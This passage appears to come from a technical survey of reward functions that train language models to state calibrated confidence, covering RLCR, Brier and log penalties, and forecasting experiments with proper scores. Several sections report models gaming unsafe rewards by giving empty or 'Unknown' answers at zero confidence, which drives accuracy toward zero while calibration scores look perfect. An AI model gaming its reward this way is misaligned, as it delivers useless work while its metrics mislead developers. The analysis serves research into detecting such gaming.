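RLCR removed nearly all the measured miscalibration on HotpotQA and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from the model no longer reporting near-certainty. Stating a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, so RLCR's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones lowered the Brier score by only about 0.025. On the other datasets, its confidence was still off by 0.21 on average.

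On mathematics problems, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy (72.7 percent against 72.9). The separate classifier matched that ECE and had a better Brier score (0.15 against RLCR's 0.17), but it requires training and running a second model.

RLCR also has the model write out its doubts before stating a confidence. This step helped less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this step, its ECE rose to 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

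### Why giving up can pay

Propriety alone does not make such a reward safe. The theory of proper scores assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, but here the event is that the model's answer is right, and the model chooses the answer. It can make the event perfectly predictable by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

Under a Brier reward with no term for correctness, a model that reports its true probability a of being correct has an expected reward of −a(1 − a). This is highest when a is 0 or 1, and it is much easier to guarantee a wrong answer than a right one. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, while its Brier score and ECE were both zero, the best possible value.

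Adding 1 for a right answer fixes the problem for the Brier score but not for the log score. With the log score, the expected reward for an honest model is

a + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

This is 0 at a = 0 but −0.19 at a = 0.5, so an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher than one with an even chance of being right. The table shows the expected reward at several values of a and includes a version that doubles the Brier penalty.

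| Chance of being right, a | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model gets a higher expected reward by giving up whenever its best available answer has an expected reward below zero. This happens when a is below 0.5 with the doubled Brier penalty and below about 0.648 with the log penalty.

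Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are open to this kind of gaming. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For a fixed q, the expected reward is a straight line in a, the probability that the answer is right, from g(q) at a = 0 to f(q) at a = 1. If the reward is proper, the curve of honest rewards touches this line at a = q, as in the earlier tangent picture, so the curve's slope there is f(q) − g(q). More accurate answers therefore never lower the honest reward if, at every confidence, the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

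Since f rises with confidence and g falls, we only need to check this as q approaches zero. For correctness minus k times the Brier score, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the reward is safe when k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe value. For the log version, f(q) falls without bound as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. Damani and colleagues had derived the same limit for rewards with a constant bonus, and Tan and colleagues extend it to bonuses that vary with confidence.

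### Gaming on practical datasets

The first evidence was mixed. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer. With the log version of the reward, the model almost always gave the invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, its accuracy was 34.4 percent and its ECE was 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log version reached 59.5 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than RLCR on both.

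Tan and colleagues then found gaming on practical datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
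| Correctness − log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

As the theory predicts, the log penalty reduced accuracy more than the doubled Brier penalty did, and both caused the largest proportional losses on hard questions. The doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by 16 percent on easy questions and by 54 percent on hard ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last reward in the table can also be gamed, but giving up yields a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1 in 75, and the model did not exploit this.

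The amount of gaming depended heavily on the dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the easier BigMath, the doubled Brier penalty had almost no effect, and the log penalty lowered accuracy on hard problems only from 32.3 to 27.5 percent, even though giving up on them would usually have earned a higher reward. A developer who sees no gaming in one experiment can't assume that the reward is safe. Calibration measures won't reveal the problem either, because giving up improves them, so developers have to check accuracy separately, preferably by difficulty.

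Even if a reward has the right optimum, training may not reach it. Tan and colleagues also tested a safe reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On DeepMath-103K, it led to accuracies of 23 to 33 percent, compared with 39 to 53 percent for the correctness-only reward. This may be because it gives very little reward for attempting hard questions. At a = 0.25, a model that reports q = a has an expected reward of 0.034, about half of that under RLCR.

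*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to models that give three answers, each with its own confidence. On medical diagnosis, the top answer was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer version. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30 percent of the time. The reward penalises this, but the model rarely produced confidences with a different sum during training, so it had little chance to learn better ones.

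### Learning from events that happen once

A model that forecasts outside events such as elections can't game the score, because it doesn't control the outcome, but noise in the reward is a problem. Whenever an event happens, a model that correctly gave it a probability of 0.7 gets a worse reward than one that forecast 0.9.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared training on probabilities with training on outcomes, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a small model for getting close to the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes-or-no outcome with that chance, and rewarded the model for getting close to the outcome. The first version reached about 75 percent correct answers after 512 problems, while the second reached about 65 percent, no better than a model rewarded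 only for using the right format. For real events, Levy therefore used prediction-market prices as the target. This worked much better than training on outcomes, which led models to answer 50 percent to every question.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that a flaw in the training method weakens the results for outcomes. The standard algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the group consists of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.9 does better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't, so 0.7 is better by 0.04 on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so all that matters is which forecast scores better. The forecast of 0.9 scores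 better 70% of the time, so the model learns to exaggerate.

### Five proper scores as rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out the division and trained on outcomes directly. They used a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, each with a summary of articles published before the forecast date. They trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper score, and kept everything else the same.

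The five scores were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family, which specifies the weight w(θ) that a score gives to each decision threshold θ. Beta(2,8) emphasises low thresholds. Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 0.5, and its weight at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5.

The table shows results on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. AUROC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. For the other three measures, lower is better.

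| Reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. The Brier reward improved it by 0.021, with a 95 percent interval from 0.012 to 0.031. The model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest ECE. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but its lead was only 0.0005, so these results are weak evidence that each model got best at what its reward measured.

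Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each of these two rewards, changing only the random seed.

| Measure | Log reward, three runs | Brier reward, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1635, 0.1669, 0.1682 |
| Log score | 0.5096, 0.5099, 0.5184 | 0.5195, 0.5263, 0.5268 |
| ECE | 0.031, 0.034, 0.063 | 0.059, 0.065, 0.073 |

Runs with the same reward differed in Brier score by up to 0.005, ten times the original lead. This time the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUROC was identical. The difference in Brier score between the rewards is therefore well within the variation between runs.

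The log reward's advantage in log score is more convincing. All three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones, and the average gap of 0.012 is about three times its standard error, estimated from the spread between runs. The gap in ECE, 0.023, is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few runs. The other three rewards had one run each, so their exact order means little, although Beta(8,8) also had the worst Brier score of the five rewards, whether the researchers used one forecast per question or the median of five forecasts. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so many of the right forecasts were low, and Beta(8,8) barely penalises errors in that range.

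Models with similar Brier scores can still make different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to break down the difference between the two rewards into bias, noise and information about the outcomes. Across the three runs, the Brier-trained models used more information, but their forecasts were noisier and more biased, and these effects nearly cancelled. If this breakdown is right, the Brier reward would suit a user who averages many forecasts, since averaging reduces noise, while the log reward would suit a user who acts on a single forecast.
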